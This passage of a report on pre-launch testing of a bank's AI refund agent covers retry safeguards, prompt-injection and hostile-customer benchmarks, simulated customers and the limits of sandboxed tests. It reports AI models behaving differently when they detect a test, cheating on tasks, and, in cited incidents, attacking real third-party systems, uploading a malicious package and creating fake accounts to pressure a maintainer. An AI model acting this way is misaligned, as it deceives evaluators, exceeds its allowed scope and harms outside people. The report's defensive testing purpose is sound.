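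Keys can also fail if the bank creates one for each conversation. A customer who disputes the same charge by chat and by email will then have two keys and may get two refunds. The bank can avoid this by tying the key to the disputed charge.

A key prevents a double payment, but the bank may still not know whether it has paid. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this by crashing an agent's software at chosen moments and replaying requests. Three simpler set-ups each repeated the action in 117 of 200 cases, while the full set of safeguards never did. Xu then switched off only the step that checks the receiving system after a crash to see whether the action went through. The software still never repeated the action, but in all 100 crashes that came just after the action, it could not determine whether the action had taken effect. A refund agent should therefore pass the timeout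 test only if the bank's own records also end up correct.

Xu's full safeguards cut the software's speed to about a seventh, but it still handled 42 actions a second on one machine and three a second on another. The imaginary bank handles fewer than three cases a minute. Xu's tests reused 24 cases, so they show how one design behaves under particular faults but don't measure how often faults occur.

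Safeguards can also cause errors, so it makes sense to test them together with the agent. Many software libraries automatically resend a request after a timeout. In Li's tests, this cut the share of episodes with no missing or repeated actions from 72% to 50%, because the library repeated the action before the model saw any error. With another safeguard, a message informed the model that the safeguard would check before any retry. One strong model then asked for human help less often, and its duplicate rate on delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

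### Hostile customers and hidden instructions

A bank needs to test how its agent handles customers who try to get money they are not owed, because some will. It also needs to test for indirect prompt injection, an attack in which a customer may send the agent a receipt or email containing instructions meant for the agent.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of hidden instructions. It analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 4.8% for agents that used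 tools, the group most like a refund agent.

Real attacks could succeed more or less often than these figures suggest. The attackers in the test had some advantages over a real criminal, because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, but they had only one turn with the agent. A persistent attacker can succeed even if the success rate per attempt is low. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main analysis.

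Newer models can be more resistant to prompt injection. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers on one benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Against the best model from another company, they succeeded 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts.

Testing with a fixed list of known attacks greatly understates how vulnerable an agent is. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), the original attacks succeeded on 0.5–4% of tasks across seven agents. When the attacker could revise each attack up to 64 times in response to the agent, the success rate rose to 31–95%. The bank should therefore hire people to attack the agent, or use software that adapts its attacks, and keep updating the tests. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*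 makes the same point about security tests in general, since real attackers keep changing their methods.

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents against hostile customers in a simulated shop, where a language model plays a customer who keeps pressing for something the policy forbids. Six models failed between 28% and 48% of the time on the basic set of tasks. A failure meant either taking a forbidden action or not reaching the correct final result, so the figures include cases where an agent resisted the fraud but refused a legitimate alternative.

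An agent could pass most fraud tests by refusing everyone. Hashemi Rad and colleagues therefore matched each hostile case with at least one honest case. In one hostile case, the customer wants a new gift card sent to an outside email address without approval. In the matching honest case, the customer wants a refund to a gift card already on the account. An agent gets credit for safe refusals in proportion to its success on the matching honest cases. If it refuses every fraudster but helps only half of the matching honest customers, it scores 50%.

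Two added guards reduced failures by only 8 and 9 percentage points on average. The guard with the 9-point reduction improved the combined score less because it also interfered with more honest requests. The model playing the fraudster sometimes refused the role, and a bank should count those runs as missing, not as passes.

Since no model resists every attack, the bank should not rely on the agent to enforce its own limits. In Xu's experiment, software that checked authorisation before each action blocked all 100 unauthorised actions, all of which went through without the check. The simplest version of the check caused no measurable slowdown. Such a check can stop a persuasive email from raising the £500 limit, but it can't detect a false story that meets all the bank's rules.

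### Using the controls before they are needed

The bank also has to test the people and systems around the agent, and the only convincing way is to use them.

**Handover.** A tester can pose as a customer with a £900 claim on a Saturday evening and time how long a clerk takes to open the case. Gibson (2026), in *Before an AI agent gets authority, make it pass a failure test*, reports the views of Pierre Le Roux, managing director of MOYO, and warns that a request sent to an unattended inbox is not effective oversight. The clerk also needs to see what the agent has already done, or they may pay the £180 again after a timeout.

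**Spending limits.** The payment system should enforce the limit on refunds, and the tester should try to break it directly. If the limit is £500 per claim, one test orders a refund of £501 and another orders two refunds of £300 for the same claim. The bank also needs an hourly limit on total refunds. The agent handles about 140 cases an hour, so refunds averaging £180 would come to at most about £25,000 an hour. A cap of £40,000 would leave room for busy periods and still stop a runaway agent.

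Someone on the night shift should press the **stop switch** while the test system is busy. If the agent takes 30 minutes to stop, it will handle about 70 more cases in that time. The testers also need to check what happens to refunds already in the queue.

**Rollback.** The bank has to restore the old software, find the affected customers, and correct their accounts. A tester can plant 50 wrong refunds in the test ledger, give the recovery team only the usual logs, and measure how many the team finds and how long it takes.

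### Setting the pass marks in advance

The bank should write down its pass marks before the tests begin. By the end of a long project, managers will want to launch, and a score of 93% can easily start to look good enough.

A test should have one pass mark for the average across all cases and another for the average on each type. Suppose the bank requires 95% overall and at least 90% for each type. The agent in the table above passes overall, with 95.6%, but fails on suspected fraud and on refunds to new accounts. The bank could launch it for duplicate charges and faulty goods only, and send the other 5% of cases to staff. That would work only if the bank can tell the types apart. This ability needs its own test, because a fraudulent claim may look like an ordinary duplicate charge.

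Some failures should block the launch whatever the average:

- a payment to someone whose identity the agent has not confirmed
- a second payment for the same claim
- a payment above the limit
- one customer's details in a message to another
- a stop switch that does not stop payments

These rules cover harm, not every mistake the model makes. If the bank required that the agent never fall for a hidden instruction, it could probably never launch the agent. But it can require that no money leaves the bank as a result, because the payment system is a further check. The bank should still count the attempts that the payment system blocks, since a rising number is a warning sign.

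After a blocking failure, the engineers have to find and fix the cause, add similar cases and run the whole test again. Repeating only the failed case proves little, because an agent that pays twice in one run out of twenty has a 95% chance of passing the repeat. Even a full test with no blocking failures does not show that the true failure rate is zero, though more runs without one can rule out lower rates.

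### Testing again after a change

Small changes to an agent can have large effects. Commey added generic rules to the prompt of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, that answered questions from documents. The number of answers that met the test's requirements for citations and content fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. Other prompt changes in the same study helped. The model is also much weaker than those a bank would use today.

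Li found similar effects in much newer models, and few people would have guessed which changes mattered. When Li removed notes about delayed data from the tool descriptions, the share of episodes with a duplicate rose from 22% to 34%. Rewording the main instructions made almost no difference. Removing one sentence that asked for every action to happen exactly once raised duplicates from 12% to 22% on faults that a simple check could resolve.

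A new model needs a full retest, including the hostile cases, even if it comes from the same family as the old one. According to figures from Schneier on Security, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases against one version of GPT-5.6, 30.4% against another and 43.9% against a third. The bank should record the exact model version it tested and, where the supplier allows it, prevent automatic updates.

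Each time the prompt or a tool changes, a core set of perhaps 100 to 200 cases can run automatically, with extra tests for whatever has changed. A new payment tool, for example, needs all the timeout and retry tests again. When the policy changes, the bank has to update the answer key before running the tests. If the claim deadline falls from 120 days to 90, an agent that correctly refuses a claim on day 100 would fail under the old key.

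### Which parts rest on evidence

Huo and colleagues offer a ten-item checklist for firms that want to deploy an agent. It covers much of what this plan covers, and also the period after launch. The evidence for the items varies.

| Checklist item | Support that the article offers |
|---|---|
| Record every step the agent takes | Judgement |
| Identify the failures most likely in the firm's field | Studies of how coding agents fail |
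| Set acceptance criteria | Judgement |
| Test the whole workflow in a copy of the live environment | Judgement |
| Set up human oversight and rollback | Judgement |
| Monitor the agent's steps after launch | Judgement |
| Collect and investigate users' reports | Judgement |
| Correct runs that are going wrong | Experiments, mostly with coding agents |
| Turn past runs into reusable lessons | Experiments on how well agents complete tasks |
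| Measure and report how thorough the testing was | Judgement, since no accepted measure exists |

The article cites studies for only one of the five pre-launch items. Those studies show that failures follow patterns, but not that looking for the patterns prevents losses. The article also cites no comparison between firms that followed such a list and firms that did not. Some of the judgements are still easy to defend. For example, a bank can reasonably check that its stop switch works without evidence from a controlled trial.

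The case for fault injection is stronger, because Li and Xu show that the failures happen and that particular safeguards prevent them, though only in simulated systems. The evidence for using adaptive attackers is also good. The number of cases and the exact pass marks are mostly matters of judgement, and Huo and colleagues say that testers have no accepted way to tell when they have tested enough.

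### Matching the cost to the risk

All this testing probably costs too much for a small shop whose agent drafts emails. The amount of testing should depend on what the agent can do alone and how much the firm or its customers could lose. The sizes below are illustrative.

| Agent's authority | Reasonable minimum |
|---|---|
| Drafts replies that staff check | 100 cases, missing and stale data, hidden instructions |
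| Makes reversible refunds up to £50 | 300 cases, all five faults, hostile customers, a stop-switch rehearsal |
| Makes refunds up to £500 | 600 cases with repeated runs, adaptive attackers, every rehearsal |
| Sends money to other banks | All of the above, more cases of the costliest types, and an independent attack team |

The imaginary bank would spend much less on preparing test cases than it could lose through the agent's errors. If two members of staff each take 20 minutes on each of the 600 cases, the work takes 400 hours and costs £12,000 at £30 an hour. The agent's errors on the two rarest types alone would cost £168,000 a month. Sending those 5,000 cases to staff at £4 each would cost £20,000.

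A program can grade most of the success rule, which keeps down the cost of repeated runs. Commey's rough figures for grading 1,000 outputs are over $1,000 for people, $10–50 for a model judge and about one cent for an exact-match check. Building the test copy of the bank's systems may well cost more than the cases and the grading combined, but the bank can reuse it to test every later change.

A firm that cannot afford the tests for one level of authority can give the agent less authority, for example by letting it prepare refunds for a clerk to approve.

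## How well do simulated customers and test systems stand in for real ones?

Researchers call the difference between an agent's results in simulation and its results with real people and systems the sim-to-real gap, a term borrowed from robotics. Two studies from 2026 measured part of this gap by replacing the simulator with people.

### How a simulated customer works

The language model that plays the customer works from a short written brief. For the hotel guest in the running example, the brief might look like this:

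| Part of the brief | Example |
|---|---|
| Persona | Tired after a trip, types short messages on a phone |
| Goal | Get £180 back on her card, and refuse a hotel voucher |
| Hidden facts | She has the receipt but mentions it only if the agent asks, and she has forgotten the date of her stay |
| Stopping rule | End the chat when the agent confirms a refund, refuses or hands over to staff, or after 30 messages |

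Much of the test is whether the agent uncovers the hidden facts. It will not see the receipt, for example, unless it asks for it. The persona is optional, and some testers leave it out so that it does not influence the conversation.

Firms use simulated customers mainly because testing with people is slow. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, expected participants to need 35–40 minutes for four conversations with a shop's agent. At that pace, running the bank's 600 test cases eight times each would take people about 750 hours, and the bank would have to repeat this for every new version of the agent. A simulator can hold thousands of conversations overnight, and it can play the same customer again after engineers change a prompt.

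### What happened when people played the customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 US adults to play the customers in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Three people attempted each of 165 shop and airline tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, with a high of 77.8%. A bank relying on the simulator that produced the highest rate would have expected the agent to fail in 22.2% of conversations instead of 36.4%, or about six failures for every ten that occurred with people.

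The models were easier to serve than people. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o used words such as "please" and "sorry" in 49% of its messages, while people used them in 15%. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. The person playing this role replied with just a name and postcode, was unsure which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o answered in complete sentences and finished in three turns.

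The models also reacted differently from people when a conversation went wrong. In an airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking, and the person bluntly rejected it and repeated that it was wrong. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised, then asked the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just identified as a different trip.

Zhou and colleagues averaged six scores into a likeness index from 0 to 100. Four cover behaviour: style, how customers share information, how they ask for clarification and how they react to errors. The fifth measures whether the agent succeeds about as often with simulated customers as with real ones on easy and hard tasks, and the sixth whether the simulator rates the agent as people do. For each kind of behaviour, the researchers divided twice the smaller figure by the sum of the simulated and real figures. GPT-4o's politeness therefore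 scores 2 × 15.3 ÷ (15.3 + 49.0), or about 48 out of 100.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index. When the researchers compared one group of human participants with another, people scored 92.7, because they also differ from each other. Scores varied widely between parts of the index. On style, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 45.1 and people scored 87.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched people on success rate but scored 61.9 overall. A simulator can therefore give about the right success rate without behaving much like a customer.

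Some firms also ask the simulated customer to rate the service, but these ratings seem unreliable for judging how real customers will feel. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale's range, and its overall performance higher by 18% of the range. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had finished the task.

However, people's ratings cannot replace a check of the database. Participants rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check. Some of those failures probably came from the benchmark's faulty answer keys, but a customer can also be happy with a wrong result, as the hotel guest might be if the agent refunded her twice.

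The participants were playing customers, with none of their own money at stake. Zhou and colleagues also used a model judge to remove conversations in which a participant played the role badly or answered the survey carelessly. This made the comparison cleaner, but real customers can be careless too, so the gap between simulators and a bank's customers could be wider than the one in the study.

### Some customers are harder to imitate

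Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for most groups, drawn from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and used GPT-4o as the agent. They chose 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. To set the levels, they had GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times per task and counted the successes.

American participants' conversations succeeded 45.2% of the time. The rate was 50.6% for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. The difference by dialect remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between the four countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

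The simulator also matched real people less closely for some groups. Seshadri and colleagues measured the gap between success rates with people and with the simulator at each level of difficulty, then averaged the gaps. The average was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants under 35, it was 13.0 for Standard American English speakers and 18.9 for Indians. A British bank can't apply these numbers to its own customers, but they are a good reason to include older people and speakers of different kinds of English in any human test.

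Simulators may also lead engineers to fix the wrong things. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator, and decided who had caused each failure. The agent alone was responsible for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. In 62.2% of the human cases, the customer had misunderstood something, left something out or otherwise strayed from the task. A bank still has to serve such customers, so if the hotel guest gives the wrong date, the agent should find the charge anyway or ask again.

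Changing only the customer simulator can change the agent's score. On all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The newer model may be a more capable customer, or it may have seen the tasks in training. Either way, a bank should not compare two vendors' scores unless both used the same simulator.

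### Where the two studies agree and differ

| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | United States, India, Kenya, Nigeria | United States |
| Tasks | 18 shop tasks | 165 shop and airline tasks |
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Success with people | 45.2% (US participants) | 63.6% |
| Success with simulators | 50.0% | Up to 77.8% |

In both studies, simulated customers were politer than people and usually made the agent look better. Zhou and colleagues found that simulators wrote far fewer short messages than people did, while Seshadri and colleagues found similar numbers of turns and words per turn for simulators and people.

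The more important difference is that simulation was too pessimistic about the hardest tasks and too optimistic about some easier ones. On tasks that GPT-4o had failed in all five simulated runs, American participants succeeded 30.8% of the time. On tasks with a 60% simulated success rate, people succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Zhou and colleagues' overall result does not contradict this, because they combined the gaps at different levels of difficulty without recording their direction.

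Chance probably explains part of the result for hard tasks. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail five runs in a row about one time in three. Some tasks in the hardest group were therefore easier than they looked, and the agent would have done better on them in a second round even with the same simulator. Chance can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because it would tend to move that group's result towards the average for all shop tasks, about 68%.

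A bank therefore cannot correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed number of points. The right correction depends on the simulator, the customers and the difficulty of the cases, and for some cases the score may need to be raised.

### Better instructions and newer models

In a test by Zhou and colleagues, telling a simulator to act more like a person made it less like one overall. They asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors. Across 50 tasks, its score for likeness to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%, but it now sounded uncertain in 13% of messages, compared with 6% for people, and it showed less emotion than before.

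When Seshadri and colleagues changed their GPT-4o simulator only by asking it to be less polite, it matched speakers of African American Vernacular English, Indians and Kenyans more closely, but Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English less closely. The change also altered the difficulty level of 11 of the 18 tasks. Giving the simulator a typical name and a city improved the match for Indians but worsened it for Kenyans.

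Models specially trained to imitate people did no better. Zhou and colleagues tested four, which scored between 46.9 and 67.2. All four made the agent look worse than people did, apparently because they struggled to follow their briefs. One sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. These models were small, so we can infer little from them about how well a larger one could do after training on a good collection of real customer conversations.

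A newer general model is not always a better simulated customer. Among Google's models, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. OpenAI's models tended to improve, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. A bank that upgrades its simulator along with its agent could make its test less realistic, and would not know which upgrade had changed the test score.

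Both agents are now old. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and several newer models have followed GPT-5.2. A better agent may handle vague or impatient customers better, which would narrow the gap in success rates. Zhou and colleagues reran part of their study with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the ranking of five simulators stayed much the same. They did not repeat the human conversations, so the rerun does not show how large the gap would be with a newer agent.

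### Using simulators with a human check

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every type of work and includes easy and hard cases. If agent A beats agent B with simulators, the smaller set should show whether A also beats B with people.

For the refund agent, the bank might run all 600 cases with two or three different simulators and have people play the customer in 150 of them. With 150 human conversations, the margin of error on the agent's success rate is about 8 percentage points. This is small enough to reveal a gap like the 14 points in the larger study, but the test may miss a gap of 5 points. The bank could recruit employees from outside the disputes team, and should add some people who are older or less fluent in English.

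The bank also has thousands of chats with its own customers, which the researchers lacked. It can count how many messages have three words or fewer, how often customers give the transaction date at the start, and how often they argue. If 30% of real messages have three words or fewer but only 1% of the simulator's do, the bank knows to fix message length before it spends money on volunteers. It should use one set of chats to improve the simulator and a different set to check it, for the same reason that it hides some test cases from its engineers.

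### Invented accounts and test payment systems

The simulated customer also needs an account, and the agent needs a payment system it can safely use. Testers have three common ways to supply these.

Testers can use synthetic accounts, which contain no real person's details, and create as many rare cases as the plan needs. But these accounts tend to be too tidy. Real customers have joint accounts, closed cards, misspelt addresses and statements that list two hotels with nearly the same name. Synthetic accounts include such complications only if somebody thought to add them.

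Masked data keeps more of this mess. The bank copies real records and replaces names, card numbers and other identifying details. Careless masking can make the test misleading. For example, if one customer has different names in two systems, the agent may fail an identity check it would pass with the real records. If the masking software shifts transaction dates at random, a claim made on day 119 may appear to miss the 120-day deadline. Privacy also remains a concern, because a hotel, a date and an amount may be enough to identify a guest.

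For payments, the bank can use a vendor's test endpoint, an address that accepts the same orders as the live service but moves no money. This is good for checking that the agent sends valid orders, but less useful for testing timing. The endpoint may answer every order in a second while the live service slows down on a busy evening, and a hotel's temporary hold on a real card may take days to disappear. The tester has to add these delays. Before relying on the endpoint, the bank can make a few small refunds to employees' own cards through the live system and compare the live replies with the endpoint's.

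Banks already use synthetic customers and data for purposes other than testing agents. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Replace Real Customers With AI Clones for Product Testing* (2026), U.S. Bank tests marketing messages on synthetic audiences that represent groups such as wealthy households. JPMorgan Chase generates synthetic financial data to simulate markets for risk management and product design, and NatWest, Monzo and Santander use synthetic data to train AI models. The article, which draws on Global Finance reporting, lists the benefits as speed, low cost and fewer compliance problems with customer data, none of which is evidence that synthetic customers behave like real ones. A synthetic audience might correctly predict which advert wealthy households prefer and still be a poor guide to how an angry customer argues about a hotel bill.

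### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also detect that the situation is artificial. In one of τ-bench's adapted tasks, the customer begins by giving an email address at example.com, a domain reserved for examples. A bank's test system could contain similar clues, such as accounts that were all opened on the same day or a payment address with "test" in its name.

Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported that Neo Research had found that two recent models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can recognise a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that help monitors catch an agent's bad behaviour are weakening. Monitors often rely on an agent's written reasoning, so a bank may not be able to tell from that reasoning whether its agent has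 recognised a test.

An agent's ability to recognise a test matters to a bank only if it changes what the agent does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, so peralice calls it very tentative.

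Anthropic's audits of another new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, also suggest that awareness of a test can affect behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge found this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The judge relied on readings of the model's internal state, because a model can recognise a test without saying so in its output. cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

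In an OpenAI study, all six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) covered long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong.

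In a refund test, an agent could easily guess wrong about what is being tested. Suppose a customer pleads for help with a £520 claim, and the agent's refund limit is £500. The agent may look for a way around the limit if it thinks the test is of helpfulness, or refuse to do anything, even pass the case to staff, if it thinks the test is of obedience. In either case, the bank learns little about how the agent would behave with a real customer.

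The bank can reduce the problem by removing obvious clues from test accounts and tool descriptions. To measure what remains, it can run 100 cases twice, changing only a line that identifies the task as a test, and compare the agent's actions. A better method, following Hsu and Arnesen's approach, is to compare similar decisions in testing and in real use. The bank can first do this in shadow mode. If the agent checks for settlement in 99% of test cases but only 90% of similar live ones, the bank has a reason not to trust the test.

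### Agents that mistake real systems for a test

Mistaking a real system for a simulated one is more dangerous than the reverse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in a partner's test environment had connected it to the open internet. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and that an internal research model attacked third-party systems.

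Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. That case dated from January, and Anthropic found it only in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no other case of similar severity.

A separate incident at AISI in July 2026 shows that wrong instructions are not the only cause. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI says no real-world harm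 resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. A bank therefore can't assume that an agent will stop once the evidence suggests that the money is real.

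These were hacking tests, and the models ran without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks. A refund agent has a much milder job, but it can cause a loss without attacking anything, because paying out money is its normal work. Suppose 400 of the bank's 600 test cases end in a refund averaging £180, and one line in a settings file points to the live payment system. A single test run would order £72,000 in real refunds. Most of the orders would probably fail if the accounts were purely invented, but if the bank used masked data, any real card numbers that the masking missed would receive money.

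### Keeping test payments away from real money

After its incident, AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered the design of the tests and their environments (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Its principle is that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

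For a bank, this matters most for payment credentials, the keys that tell a payment system who is sending an order. The test agent should have keys that work only on the test endpoint and that the live system rejects. A live key with a setting marked "test" is much weaker protection, because one wrong setting makes it live again. The network should also block every address the test does not need, so that a mistake in a settings file produces an error instead of a payment.

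The test system should deliver all outgoing messages to an internal mailbox. Masked records may still contain real email addresses or phone numbers, and a customer who receives a message about a simulated refund will reasonably expect the money.

The bank has to test this isolation before it runs the agent. An engineer can try to sign in to the live payment system with the test keys and to reach it from the test network. Both attempts should fail and set off an alert. Staff should then watch for such alerts while the agent runs, because searching the logs months later would be too late to stop a payment.

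Shadow mode needs a different arrangement because the agent has to read live accounts. It can have permission to read them but no payment key.

When the agent goes live, the bank should search the agent's instructions and tool descriptions for any leftover statement that it is working in a test. The statement would be false, and the agent might act on it while handling a customer's money.

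## How do serious failures arise in live financial work, and why do tests miss them?

Testing an agent without access to real money protects customers but misses much of what goes wrong in live work. A typical test case starts with clean records, involves one customer and ends after a few minutes. In live work, the records contain earlier mistakes, and thousands of customers deal with the same agent at once. Some losses are discovered only when someone reconciles the accounts (checks them against an outside record such as a bank statement).

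### Errors that carry over from month to month

An agent that keeps a small firm's books might file a £400 customer refund under marketing costs in March. In April it would check March's entries to see how the firm treats refunds, and file April's refunds the same way. By December the books would suggest that the firm has a good product and a large marketing budget, when in fact the product is faulty. The cash total would be right throughout, and no single entry would look alarming.

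A one-month test would probably miss this. If an agent has a 95% chance of closing any given month without leaving a lasting error, its chance of a clean year is 0.95^12, or 54%.

AccountingBench, a 2025 test from the software company Penrose, compared AI models' bookkeeping with a human accountant's across a year of a real software firm's accounts. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Later in the year, balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

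Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes how newer models fail on month-end tasks written by more than 40 accounting professionals. Faulty reasoning was the main cause of 79% of Claude Fable 5's failures and 75% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model might spot a discrepancy early on, then leave it out of the final journal entry or contradict it. But each task covers a fictional company at a single month-end, so the benchmark can't show whether a newer model's mistake in one month causes errors in the next.

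An agent can also cause problems when it succeeds at its task. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent may take an unexpected step towards its assigned goal and create a weakness that is hard to spot, and that such problems can compound as it keeps working in a bank's systems. For example, a refund agent that cannot find a customer's record might create a second one. The customer gets her refund and the test case passes, but the bank now has two records for her, and its fraud checks may read the wrong one.

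### One misreading, thousands of accounts

Suppose that on 1 June the bank changes its claim deadline to 90 days from the date of the card statement, but the agent reads this as 90 days from the purchase. A statement can arrive up to a month after a purchase, so the agent wrongly refuses customers who claim more than 90 days after the purchase but within 90 days of the statement date.

If the bank ran its 600 test cases in May, they showed only how the agent read the old rule. Adding more cases would not have helped, because cases that depend on the same reading of the same sentence pass or fail together. Hundreds of them can provide little more information than one.

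A short trial can therefore favour the wrong agent. Agent D makes about 1,000 unrelated errors every month. Agent E usually makes none, but in one month out of ten it misreads something and gets 10,000 cases wrong. Both average 1,000 errors a month, but agent E has a 90% chance of making no errors in a one-month trial.

The same problem can affect many firms at once if they use similar models. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) warn that agents with similar models and goals could send their payments at the same moments. Banks would then need more cash during the day, and payment systems could become congested. For instance, thousands of companies' agents might all conclude that it is to their advantage to hold cash until the last hour before a deadline. Few agents make payments yet, so this is a prediction based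 partly on how trading algorithms behave, and a bank could not check it by testing only its own agent.

### Month-end, outages and market shocks

Some conditions are rare because they occur only on certain dates. On the last working day of the month, a bank's ledger might accept refunds but not post them until the next morning. If this lasts four hours, an agent that handles 140 cases an hour could tell about 560 customers that their money has arrived when it has not. A team that runs its tests on an ordinary Tuesday afternoon won't see this failure.

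Combinations of conditions are rarer still. If a payment system has four outages a year and they fall on random days, one will hit a month-end about once in eight years. In practice, month-end outages will probably happen more often, because heavy month-end traffic can help cause them. For the same reason, an outage is likely to come when the agent has the most cases to handle.

The people who watch the agent are also busier at these times. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Force Finance to Fix the Sandbox Problem* (2026) describes finance teams whose AI models ran well in a pilot but whose dashboards went unread once quarter-end deadlines arrived. If a bank relies on an employee to check unusual refunds, a pilot in a quiet month tests that safeguard when the employee has the most time for it.

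A market shock can change the effect of a routine action. In one crypto crash that the newsletter writer White described, Bitcoin fell by about 10% within minutes and the Solana token by 40%. Market depth, the volume of orders near the current price, fell by more than 80% on major exchanges. An agent that sells a shop's crypto takings every evening might normally place an order equal to 2% of that depth. After an 80% fall, the same order would equal 10% of the remaining depth and could push the price down much further, an effect that a test with steady prices would not show.

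### Customers who share a weakness

Tests with hostile customers usually treat each attacker separately, but in live work attackers talk to each other. For example, one customer might discover that the refund agent accepts an edited screenshot as proof that a hotel cancelled a booking, and post the trick on a forum. Over a weekend, 2,000 people could use it to claim £180 each.

The bank loses £360,000 over 48 hours, and a limit on total refunds may not prevent this. The false claims add £7,500 an hour to ordinary refunds of up to £25,000 an hour, so the total would never reach an hourly limit of £40,000. An alert for a sudden rise in one type of claim, or for many claims with nearly identical evidence, would be more likely to catch the false claims.

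Attackers already run repeated campaigns against agents that can make payments. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor that the OECD compiles from news reports with the help of AI, describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. In both, malicious websites contained hidden instructions that led visiting agents to make unauthorised payments or trust fake sites. Once written, each page could manipulate any vulnerable agent that opened it.

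### Agents that deal with other agents

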